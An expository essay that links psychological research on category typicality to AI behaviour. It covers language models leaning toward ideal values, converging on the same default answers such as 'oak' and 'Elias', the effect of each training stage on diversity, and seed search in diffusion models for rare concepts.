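Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, but people rate them as poor examples of birds. The family resemblance score allows for this because it counts each kind of bird once, so a larger chicken population would not change any number in the table. Concept frequency, however, rises with every photograph of a chicken added to the training set.

In 1976, Mervis, Jack Catlin and Rosch compared typicality ratings with how often people listed each item as a category member and how often its name appeared in printed English. Typicality was related to how often people listed an item, but not to word frequency. However, word frequency is a crude measure of experience, because a word like "chicken" also appears in recipes and on menus, where few people are thinking about birds.

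Lawrence Barsalou distinguished three possible sources of typicality in 1985. *Central tendency* is an item's average similarity to the other members, which is close to family resemblance. *Frequency of instantiation* is how often people have encountered the item as a member of the category. An *ideal* is a quality that serves the category's purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* illustrates this with foods to eat on a diet, for which the ideal is zero calories. The ideal can affect typicality even though few or none of the foods dieters eat reach it.

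For ordinary categories such as birds and fruit, Barsalou found that central tendency predicted typicality best, but ideals and frequency of instantiation also contributed. For categories formed to achieve a goal, such as diet foods, ideals and frequency of instantiation mattered and central tendency added little. So frequency does affect typicality when it means how often people think of something as a member of the category. People see many chickens, but they may rarely think of one as an example of a bird.

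The way captions name typical and atypical members can make it harder to infer a model's default from its training data. If an image model draws a songbird for the prompt "a bird", songbirds may be common in its training images. But captions may also use the word "bird" more often for songbirds than for chickens. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to count how often each animal appears with the word "bird", as well as how often it appears at all.

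### Prototypes or remembered examples

Rosch and Mervis measured which attributes members share, and did not claim to know how the mind stores or uses them. Rosch later wrote in *Principles of Categorization* that her principles were not meant as a model of how adult speakers process categories. A person could therefore find robins typical without having any summary of birds in memory.

In 1978, Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed exemplar theory, in which people remember individual examples and classify a new item by comparing it with all of them. Like prototype theory, it predicts typicality effects, because a robin resembles many remembered birds and a penguin resembles few. To distinguish the two theories, they needed an item close to the prototype but with few close neighbours in its own category.

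They used items with four features, each of which could take one of two values, written here as 1 or 0:

- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The most common value of every feature in category A is 1, so the prototype is 1111. The item 1110 matches it on three features and 1010 on only two. If people compare items with a prototype, they should find 1110 easier to classify than 1010.

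Exemplar theory predicts the opposite. In a simplified version, the similarity of two items is s raised to the power of the number of features on which they differ, and the probability of choosing category A is

P(A | x) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

where S_A and S_B are the item's total similarities to the members of each category. Suppose s is 0.2, so that each difference makes two items a fifth as similar. The item 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and from two members of B. Its totals are 1.32 for A and 0.41 for B, so the probability of a correct choice is 76%. The item 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of A and from no member of B. Its totals are 1.42 and 0.13, which gives 92%. In Medin and Schaffer's experiment, learners made fewer errors with 1010, as exemplar theory predicts.

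Defenders of prototypes replied that this arrangement favours memorisation because it has only nine items, and the members of each category have too little in common for a summary to help much. David Smith and John Paul Minda later found that prototypes described people's judgements better when the categories were dot patterns scattered around a central pattern. People may well use both methods, depending on how many examples they have seen and how similar those examples are.

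The role frequency can play depends on the theory. Under exemplar theory, each encounter leaves a separate memory, so repetition adds to the totals in the formula. Robert Nosofsky confirmed in 1988 that showing people a particular colour more often made them rate it, and colours close to it, as more typical of its category. Frequency and resemblance therefore combine in this theory, much as they did in the calculation with okapis and zebras.

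### Typical even numbers

In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman tested categories that have clear definitions. People rated 4 as a better example of an even number than 106, and were quicker to confirm that typical members belonged to a category, as they are with birds. The same people said that a number is either even or not. If typicality effects appear even where everyone knows the definition, they can't prove that a category has no definition.

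Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept may have both a core that determines what belongs to it and a set of rough cues for recognising members quickly. On this view, 4 fits the cues for an even number better than 106 does, but the core treats them alike. This weakens the argument against definitions from ratings and reaction times, but leaves the other evidence in place. For example, 106 is clearly even, but students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study contradicted their own earlier answers about whether bookends are furniture.

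Hampton (2007) argues in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* that the main ideas of prototype theory can account for both typicality and degrees of membership. An item belongs to a category if it is similar enough to the prototype. Everyone accepts items well above that threshold, but some are more typical than others. A penguin, for example, can be an atypical bird without anyone doubting that it is a bird. For items near the threshold, small changes in how a person weighs the attributes can change whether they count the item as a member.

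### The pet fish problem

Prototype theory has more difficulty with combinations. A guppy is a typical pet fish, but it is not a typical pet, like a dog, or a typical fish, like a trout. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used this example in 1981 to criticise the idea that people could work out the typicality of a combination from its parts. One rule at the time, taken from fuzzy set theory, gave an item the lower of its two separate scores:

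typicality as a pet fish = min(typicality as a pet, typicality as a fish)

Suppose a guppy scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. The rule of taking the lower score gives it 0.4 as a pet fish, but people would rate it near the top of the scale. Averaging doesn't help either, because an average can't exceed the higher score.

Hampton replied that people combine the attributes of the two concepts instead of the scores. They begin with everything they associate with pets and with fish, and then remove whatever conflicts. For example, they remove "warm and cuddly" because a fish can't be, and "often eaten" because people don't eat their pets. Finally, they add what they know about actual pet fish, such as that many live in bowls. The guppy fits the resulting prototype well.

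Hampton also found that people don't treat combined concepts as strict logic requires. They accepted chess as "a sport which is also a game", but not as a sport. This is hard to explain if people check two separate definitions, but makes sense if they compare chess with a single blended prototype in which the attributes of games count heavily.

His account is weaker as a general theory of how concepts combine, because the last step depends on having met the combination before. People know that pet fish live in bowls because they have seen pet fish, and they could not have worked this out from dogs and trout. Nobody has such knowledge of a dolphin with thorns, so only the first two steps remain, and they don't determine where the thorns go or how large they are. Someone asked to draw the animal has to invent those details, but can draw an ordinary dolphin without inventing anything.

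### Whether language models favour the ideal

Psychologists later extended Barsalou's work on ideals from ratings to spontaneous answers. When Adam Bear and colleagues asked people for the first number that came to mind for quantities such as daily hours of television, the answers reflected what people thought was both average and ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues looked for the same tendency in language models in *Exploring Value Biases* (2024) and expanded that study in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025).

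The researchers began with an invented hobby called "glubbing", which a model could not already know about. The prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. In one condition, the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades to people who did more of it, while in another, people who did less got higher grades. They then asked GPT-4 for the first number of hours that came to mind, and repeated each condition 100 times.

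The answers shifted towards the hours with the best grades. When the researchers asked for the average instead, GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly from the true distribution. The model could estimate the average, but it answered differently when the prompt didn't ask for it. The researchers set the frequencies themselves, so an uneven distribution can't explain the shift. But the prompt stressed that more glubbing was better, and the model may have treated this as a cue about what to answer. The result shows that praise in a prompt can shift an answer, which is less surprising than a bias already in the model.

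For real quantities, the researchers asked separately for an average A, an ideal I and an unspecified value S, which they call the sample. They measured the shift as

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

which is positive when the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. In one run at temperature zero, GPT-4 gave 3.5 hours of television a day as the average, 2 as the ideal and 2.5 as the sample. The shift is 1 hour, two thirds of the distance from the average to the ideal.

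The 2024 results are weak evidence. The sample was on the ideal side for 24 of 36 quantities, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if both sides were equally likely. But the prompt asked for "the first number that comes to mind", and GPT-4 often seems to have answered with a small number whatever the question. Its average sample was between 2 and 4 for 25 of the 36 quantities, including 3.7 calories a day and 3.2 hours of sleep a night. Because the ideal was usually lower than the average, and often zero, a tendency to give small numbers would put most samples on the ideal side.

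The later version used 500 concepts from ten domains and a plainer question: how many hours of television does a person watch in a day? Prompts failed for 10 concepts, and the average and ideal were equal for 46. Of the remaining 444 samples, 304 (68%) were on the ideal side. Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested other models, including five Llama models both before and after post-training:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
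|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

Every model except the smallest Llama 2 base model showed a statistically significant shift. Within each family, larger models leaned further towards the ideal, and post-training increased the share in all five pairs. With fewer than 500 concepts, the small difference for the 13-billion-parameter model could be due to chance, but the agreement across the pairs makes a general effect more likely.

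Comparing these shares with 50% assumes that, without a pull towards the ideal, a sample is equally likely to fall on either side of the average. This may not be true for lopsided quantities. If nine drivers have no parking tickets this year and a tenth has ten, the average is one, but the most common number is zero, which is also the ideal. A model that gave the most common answer would fall on the ideal side of the average without any preference for good driving. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because it uses a bell curve, where the most common value is also the average. For the 500 real concepts, some of the shift could come from favouring the most common value.

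In a medical test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times in weeks for 35 sets of four symptoms. In 26 sets, its estimate differed from its own stated average in the direction of the ideal. The ideal was shorter than the average in 30 sets, so the estimates were usually shorter than the average GPT-4 had stated. The researchers warn that a hospital relying on such estimates might discharge patients too early. The comparison doesn't use real recovery times, so it shows that GPT-4's answers are inconsistent but not which answer is closer to the truth.

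The researchers also tested prototypes by giving GPT-4 six descriptions for each of eight concepts, such as an uninspiring high-school teacher who basically knows the material. GPT-4 rated how average, how ideal and how good an example each one was. In 39 of 46 cases, the example rating differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal rating. The combined scores fit less well with the idea that a prototype blends the average and the ideal. A blend's score should lie between the other two, but for six of the eight concepts the prototype score was higher than both. For salad, the average and ideal scores were both 4.5 and the prototype score was 5.44. GPT-4 may give higher numbers when asked about good examples, which would also put most example ratings on the ideal side.

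Across concepts, the size of the shift in the model was almost uncorrelated with the size of the shift in people (−0.02), when each was measured relative to the distance between average and ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that models and people both tend to favour the ideal but have different ideals. But the measure is unstable when the average and the ideal nearly coincide, and a few extreme values could hide a real correlation. In the 2024 data, for example, GPT-4 gave 12.02 as the average number of car washes a year, 12 as the ideal and 3.34 as the sample, so the shift was more than 400 times the distance.

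It is still unclear where a model's ideals come from. The project page for *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) lists pretraining text and training on human preferences as possible sources, and reports that prompts designed to remove the bias did not remove all of it. Pretraining appears to be one source, since the base models leaned towards the ideal before any training on preferences. People write a great deal about how much sleep, exercise and television is good for them, and a model trained on this text may learn the recommended amount along with the usual one.

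## Which answer language models choose when many are valid

When people list the members of a category, they usually name typical ones first. Language models also favour a few familiar members, but their answers vary much less. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models the prompt "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and 95% of the answers were "oak". The prompt didn't request a particular tree, so "oak" was a default rather than an override. Hundreds of other trees would have been equally correct, so correctness can't explain why "oak" was so common.

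### One-word answers from 105 models

The models in the census come from more than 20 developers and range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Parikh wrote 96 prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a ...", and sent each one to every model eight times, each time in a new conversation. He requested a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. A program then merged plurals and spelling variants and counted identical answers.

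Counting identical words avoids a weakness of earlier studies, which judged similarity by comparing numerical representations of the answers' meanings. According to a reanalysis that Parikh cites, 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers passed one such study's threshold for similarity.

The *modal answer* is the most common answer in a set. In 28 of the 96 categories, it made up at least 80% of the answers. These modal answers included "Sahara" for a desert (99%), "hammer" for a tool (95%), and "rose" for a flower and "carrot" for a vegetable (92% each). In the median category, the modal answer made up 58%. Answers varied most for virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%.

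One prompt, "Pick a word", set no category. The models answered "serendipity" 372 times out of 816 (46%). The next most common word, "apple", appeared 44 times.

The one-word limit does not seem to cause this agreement. When Parikh removed it and counted the first answer in each reply, "oak" still made up 95% of the answers for trees and "apple" 84% of those for fruit. Names of people were an exception. The most common painter was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it, perhaps because "Picasso" is easier to give as one word.

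The 87 models from major developers gave the most common answer 64% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the other 18, so small models don't explain the agreement either.

To compare individual models, Parikh calculated how surprising each answer was, given the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of different answers. The 1 and the V keep the result finite when no other model gave the answer. An answer with a share of one half has a surprisal of about 1 bit, and surprisal rises by about 1 bit each time the share halves.

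Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average surprisal, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30. Some of Phi-4's unusual answers were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, but 15 of the 22 that Parikh checked by hand were valid. Reasoning before answering made the models' answers more conventional. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal was 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 with it.

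### Whether models choose the most frequent word

The modal answer is usually not the most common word among the candidates, which suggests that word frequency doesn't determine what models choose. Parikh compared the frequencies of all the answers that any model had given, using several large collections of text. The modal answer was the most common word in the text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in ordinary text, but it made up only 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

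Frequency has some influence, since models tended to choose more frequent words more often within a category (an average rank correlation of 0.30). But the most common answer made up 63% of answers on average, compared with the 12% it would have made up if models had chosen candidates in proportion to their frequency.

A model might exaggerate differences in frequency, as sampling at a low temperature does. This could explain why one answer is so dominant, but not why that answer is "carrot". Raising every word's frequency to the same power leaves the words' ranking unchanged, so "potato" would still come first.

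The test counts every use of a word, so it has the same weakness as Mervis, Catlin and Rosch's comparison of word frequency with typicality. It rules out overall word frequency as the explanation for which answer models choose, but their choices could still depend on how often people write phrases like "vegetables such as carrots", which the census did not measure.

### How models compare with people

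If models choose typical members, their answers should resemble the ones people think of first. Parikh compared the models' answers with those in a 2004 survey that asked American students to list members of categories. The survey recorded how many students named each item first, and 20 of its categories matched categories in the census.

The models were more concentrated than the students in 18 of the 20 categories. The modal answer took 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of the students' first answers. Some answers that were common among students almost disappeared:

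| Category | Answer | Models | Students' first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | Orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

Occupations and countries were the two exceptions. Most students named their own country, but a language model has no obvious country of its own. A model may also avoid "tomato" because it is botanically a fruit, but that reason does not apply to "orange".

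Pooling all the answers could exaggerate the difference, because each model answered eight times and each student once. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in each of the 14 categories with complete student data. The leading answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'.

Human typicality explains these results only in part. In the 14 categories, 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student gave first, so models rarely choose something a person would not think of. But models and students had the same most common answer in only five categories. In the other nine, exaggerating the students' preferences would have produced a different top answer. The comparison is also imperfect, because the students were a narrow group and listed many items, while the models named one.

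### The shared second choice

When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", "broccoli" made up 83% of the vegetable answers other than "carrot", and "mango" made up 77% of the fruit answers other than "apple".

Asking for something unusual has a similar result. Parikh gave the prompt "Name an unusual fruit" to an earlier panel of 44 models, which named 12 different fruits. Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. The same models had named only four fruits in response to the plain fruit prompt, so the word "unusual" added some variety, but it mainly replaced the typical fruit with a typical unusual one.

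Telling a model not to give its most common answer also shifts the concentration to another answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of attempts.

### How a preference for typical text narrows the answers

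In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that the people who rate answers during post-training cause much of this narrowing. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters therefore prefer typical text even when it is no better, training on their ratings will make a model's answers more typical.

To derive the effect, let p(y) be the probability that a reference model gives answer y before training on preferences. The rating that y receives is

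r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

where q(y) is its real quality and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Developers train the model to earn high ratings, but they usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If π is the distribution after training, the objective is to maximise

average of r(y) − β · average of log [π(y) / p(y)]

with both averages taken over answers drawn from π. The second average measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. A standard result gives the best distribution as

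π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Substituting the formula for r(y) turns the term α log p(y) into an extra factor of p(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y) / β)

For equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out, so training raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results.

Suppose three jokes are equally good and have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If α equals β, the power is 2. Dividing the squares (0.49, 0.04 and 0.01) by their sum, 0.54, gives new probabilities of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A temperature of 0.5 would make the same change, but here training has built it into the model. A larger α or a smaller β makes the effect stronger. A less typical joke can still become the most likely if its quality is high enough to outweigh the difference in probability.

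The evidence for α comes from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether people gave higher helpfulness ratings to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. They estimated α at 0.57 using a base model from the Llama 3.1 family and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. When the difference in probability between the two answers increased by one standard deviation, the odds that people rated the more probable answer as more helpful rose by 42 to 47%.

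These estimates show that people tended to rate more probable text as more helpful, but not necessarily because it was typical. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. The α in the formula also applies to the probability of a whole answer, but the researchers measured the average per token. These are equal only for one-token answers, so the estimates don't show what power applies to a story or a joke.

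The formula also assumes that the reference model and the standard of typicality are the same. In practice, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before training it on preferences. The fine-tuned model may already be narrow, and the formula then describes only the narrowing that preference training adds.

### Asking for several answers at once

The researchers' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that the most likely response depends on the prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, the most likely response is a particular joke, but when it asks for a set with probabilities, the most likely response is a set that may represent the variety the model learned in pretraining.

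In tests on several models, *Verbalized Sampling* measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between responses, expressed as a percentage. A program calculated similarity from numerical representations of the texts:

| Task | One response at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11% | 18% | 22% |
| Stories | 22% | 30% | 35% |
| Jokes | 30% | 59% | 63% |

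Much of the gain came from asking for a list. For jokes, a plain list gained 29 percentage points, and requesting probabilities added only four more. People who compared pairs of outputs also found the sets with probabilities the most varied. Another language model scored the quality of the outputs, and the average changed little. Some scores fell, including the one for jokes by Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which dropped from 84 to 76.

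The probabilities made even less difference on questions with many short answers. Models covered 10% of the valid answers when they gave one at a time, 64% with plain lists and 67% with lists that included probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage from probabilities on similar questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the valid ones with a plain request for all of them and 87% when the request included probabilities. A smaller Llama model did slightly better with probabilities (94%) than without (92%).

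An example from *Verbalized Sampling* shows a limit of the method. Claude Sonnet 4 answered "California" to 95 of 100 requests for a US state. With verbalized sampling, it gave five lists of 20 answers, which named 20 different states in total and included California only 5 times. If no list repeated a state, all five contained the same 20 states, so the method added variety within each response but not between responses.

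Jang and colleagues found a related difference between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, making one choice per request. It chose A all 200 times. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the correct proportions, but this is a weak test of knowledge because the prompt contained the numbers.

Their test with opinion surveys is more informative, because the model had to estimate the proportions itself. The usual method is to have a model answer as a series of imaginary people and then add up the answers. For 100 survey questions, the researchers compared the results of both methods with real surveys. They measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the maximum. The distance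 was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as imaginary people and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution directly. The model therefore had some information about less common opinions that its individual answers did not reflect.

### Which training stage narrows the answers

The typicality-bias account blames training on preferences. To test this, researchers need copies of a model saved after each stage of training, which a few open projects provide. Parikh gave the census prompts to three such series, 20 times per prompt, and measured how often each copy gave the modal answer of the 105 models:

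| Stage | OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion | Tülu 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After training on preferences | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

The largest change in every series occurred during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training. The variety of each model's own answers also fell most at that stage. Some of this change comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, because a base model may instead continue the prompt with unrelated text.

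To allow for this, Parikh examined the probabilities each model assigned to the leading candidates, usually about six per category. The base models already ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest OLMo model, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the modal answer's average share of the candidates' probability from 44% to 58%. So in most categories, pretraining had already determined which answer ranked first, and fine-tuning made that answer more dominant.

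Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that showed the format but did not cover the test topics. The model still used certain images most often, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%.

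Unlikely metaphors had even less effect. The model did not learn to compare time to a sandwich after training on one example, and it still described time as a river in 48% of its metaphors. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing favourites but doesn't introduce new ones. In their own experiments, however, the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when it was repeated five to seven times.

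They also found strong favourites in base models, which have had no post-training. When the prompt was a plain introduction to a metaphor, the base Llama model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the introduction, the model chose a river 87% of the time. A prompt alone can therefore narrow a base model's answers. Human writing may not be the source of the favourites, though, because recent pretraining data may include text by earlier AI assistants, and the added phrase could make the model imitate them.

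Other researchers attribute more of the narrowing to later stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Liu (2026) found supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity but direct preference optimisation reduced it. In one test after post-training, between 40% and 79% of the questions received answers that all had the same meaning.

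Jang and colleagues found that both stages contributed. They prompted OLMo 2 after each stage of training to sample from specified distributions, and measured the total variation distance between its samples and the target. The distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training does not seem to have this effect in every case. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code, without instructions, did slightly better than the base model, at 0.17 compared with 0.20. The version trained to follow instructions scored 0.54.

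These studies measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. The census table records how closely a model agrees with other models, while Liu measured whether one model repeats itself. A model can repeat itself without agreeing with the others, as Claude Fable 5 did when it answered "gouda" to all eight requests for a cheese. The models and training methods also differ. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a study by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference training.

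Preference training therefore can't be the only cause of mode collapse, and in the census it was not the main one. The typicality-bias formula may still describe what preference training adds. The formula raises probabilities to a power, which preserves their order, so it also fits the finding that base models already rank first many of the answers that models favour after preference training.

"Serendipity" is harder to explain. The largest OLMo base model never gave it in 199 valid answers. It was the most common answer after supervised fine-tuning, at 14%, but fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain the word. In some of them, an artificial tool for picking random words returns it, which may be how the model learned to give this answer. Parikh notes that this link is only a correlation.

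Later training can also restore variety. Two DeepSeek models in the census, V3-0324 and V3.2, descend from the same base model. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in each of 35 categories, and V3.2 did so in only seven.

### Models that are too diverse

A model can also give more varied answers than the people it is meant to represent. Skobelev and colleagues measured this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

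C = Σ p(y)²

They divided the model's collision probability by that of the target population. The model is too narrow if the ratio is above 1 and too diverse if it is below 1. The three jokes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have a collision probability of 0.54. Squaring and rescaling those probabilities raises it to 0.83, so the ratio is about 1.5.

The researchers tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large social surveys. Three gave too narrow a range of answers, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The researchers also compared the models' programs with human solutions to the same problems, using structural similarity instead of exact matches. Those ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs were more varied than the human ones.

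Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. The researchers also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the human answers, so the gap must shrink to zero as the predictions approach the true distribution. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily narrow a model; it depends on whether the example answers have the variety of the target population. Typical assistant training doesn't aim to reproduce any particular population.

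Matching a population's answers is useful for simulating a survey, but users don't always want this. A model that matched the American students would answer "United States" to two thirds of requests for a country. For a request like "Name a tree", developers would first have to decide whose answers the model should resemble, or whether every tree should be equally likely.

### Repeated names in stories

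A story leaves many more choices open than a one-word answer, but models still make the same choices repeatedly. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", to collect 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these stories, 88% contained at least one word from a set of 11. More than half included a lighthouse, and 26% included the name Elias.

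The researchers then looked for the source of these words in the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with public data. They compared how often the words occurred per million words of text:

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
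| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

All four words are more common in the post-training stories than in novels, so post-training is a plausible source. But their frequency in those stories alone can't explain their dominance either. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories (about 4%) contain any of the 11 words, and "Elias" is 46 times as common in the generated stories as in the post-training ones. The last column combines four models, so it doesn't show exactly how much OLMo 3 amplified each word.

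The 11 words are more common in the data for later training stages. They appear in 3% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8% of those for preference training and 11% of those for reinforcement learning. This would fit the idea that raters favour such stories, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. Comparing these with the rejected answers would show whether the words helped a story get chosen.

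The researchers also suggest that lighthouse stories may dominate partly because training suppressed the alternatives, though they have not tested this. Many of the post-training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content, which models may learn to avoid. The remaining stories would then have a disproportionately large influence.

The names a model uses most often can change from one version to the next. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) tracked recurring characters in Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4 named characters Elena Vasquez in 30% of responses and Elena Rodriguez in 17%, while Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 73%. By October 2025, Elena Rodriguez had disappeared from all the versions tested. When the prompt asked for two characters, Elena Vasquez often appeared with Marcus Chen, but this pairing was almost gone by 2026.

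Banning the most common names doesn't solve the repetition. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested ways to reduce it in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Without any intervention, two characters chosen at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. When names were banned, the models repeated other names instead, much as GPT-4o moved from 42 to 37. The bans also more than halved the share of characters whose names appear in official name registers, because the models began to invent names.

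A method that kept track of earlier choices worked better. The model first wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. A program chose among the sets, giving less weight to names the model had already used often. This reduced the chance of a match from 7.3% to 0.4%, while the share of real names stayed close to its original level. Using placeholders and asking for several sets of names alone reduced matches by 89%, and tracking earlier names brought the reduction to 95%.

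## Whether a rare concept was never learned or is only hard to reach

Verbalized sampling got language models to tell jokes that they rarely told when asked for one joke at a time, so the models could already produce those jokes. An image model that draws an ordinary frog when asked for a hairy one may likewise be able to draw a hairy frog, but seldom do so from the usual prompt and random starting noise. Or it may never have learned enough to draw one.

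A model that never learned a concept needs further training, usually with more pictures, but better steering may be enough if the concept is only hard to reach. Crowding out is possible only in the second case, because a stronger concept can't displace something the model was unable to draw. But a concept can also be hard to reach without any competitor, for example because the model learned it only weakly.

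### Testing an unchanged model

If a model with unchanged weights produces the rare concept under a different starting noise, guidance or wording, it had learned the concept. The simplest version of this test repeats the same prompt with different seeds. If each picture has a probability p of showing the concept, the probability that at least one of n pictures shows it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that draws a rare concept correctly 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 pictures, but only an 8% chance in four. A user who tries four seeds may therefore wrongly conclude that the model can't draw the concept. No number of failures can prove that the model never learned it, because another seed or wording might have worked.

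A success counts only if the concept came from the model and not from the input. If a prompt describes an okapi as a brown animal with a giraffe-like head and striped hindquarters, a model might draw one without ever having connected the animal with the word "okapi". Pictures supply even more information. A reference drawing of a clock at 2:35, for example, shows where the hands go.

### Searching for a better starting noise

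Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, measured how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 fails on rare objects. They generated 100 pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, checked them with a separate classifier, and counted how often each class's name and synonyms appeared in about two billion LAION captions. Accuracy was 97% for classes with more than a million mentions and 94% for those with 10,000 to a million, but only 52% for the 256 classes with fewer than 10,000. The failures included pay phones and oxygen masks.

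Many of these classes had thousands of mentions, which the researchers thought should be enough for a model to learn what a pay phone looks like. They suggest the difficulty comes from the starting noise. Training combines a common concept with many different noise samples, and a rare one with far fewer. The model may then turn almost any starting noise into a dog, but only a small part of the possible noise into a pay phone.

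Their method, SeedSelect, searches for that part:

1. The user supplies a few photographs of the concept, typically three to five.
2. A CLIP model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the program averages the lists.
3. The image model generates a picture from the prompt and some random noise.
4. The program calculates a loss, which is low if the picture's CLIP representation is close to the average and its appearance is close to that of the photographs. The CLIP term has a weight of 0.9 and the appearance term 0.1.
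5. The program works backwards through the denoising steps to find which changes to the starting noise would lower the loss. It makes those changes and repeats the process from step 3 until the loss stops falling.

The search usually takes one to four minutes on a powerful graphics processor and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the main tests, which used up to 50 photographs per class, accuracy on the rare ImageNet classes rose from 52% to 76%. On about 7,000 rare species from the iNaturalist collection, it rose from 27% to 69%.

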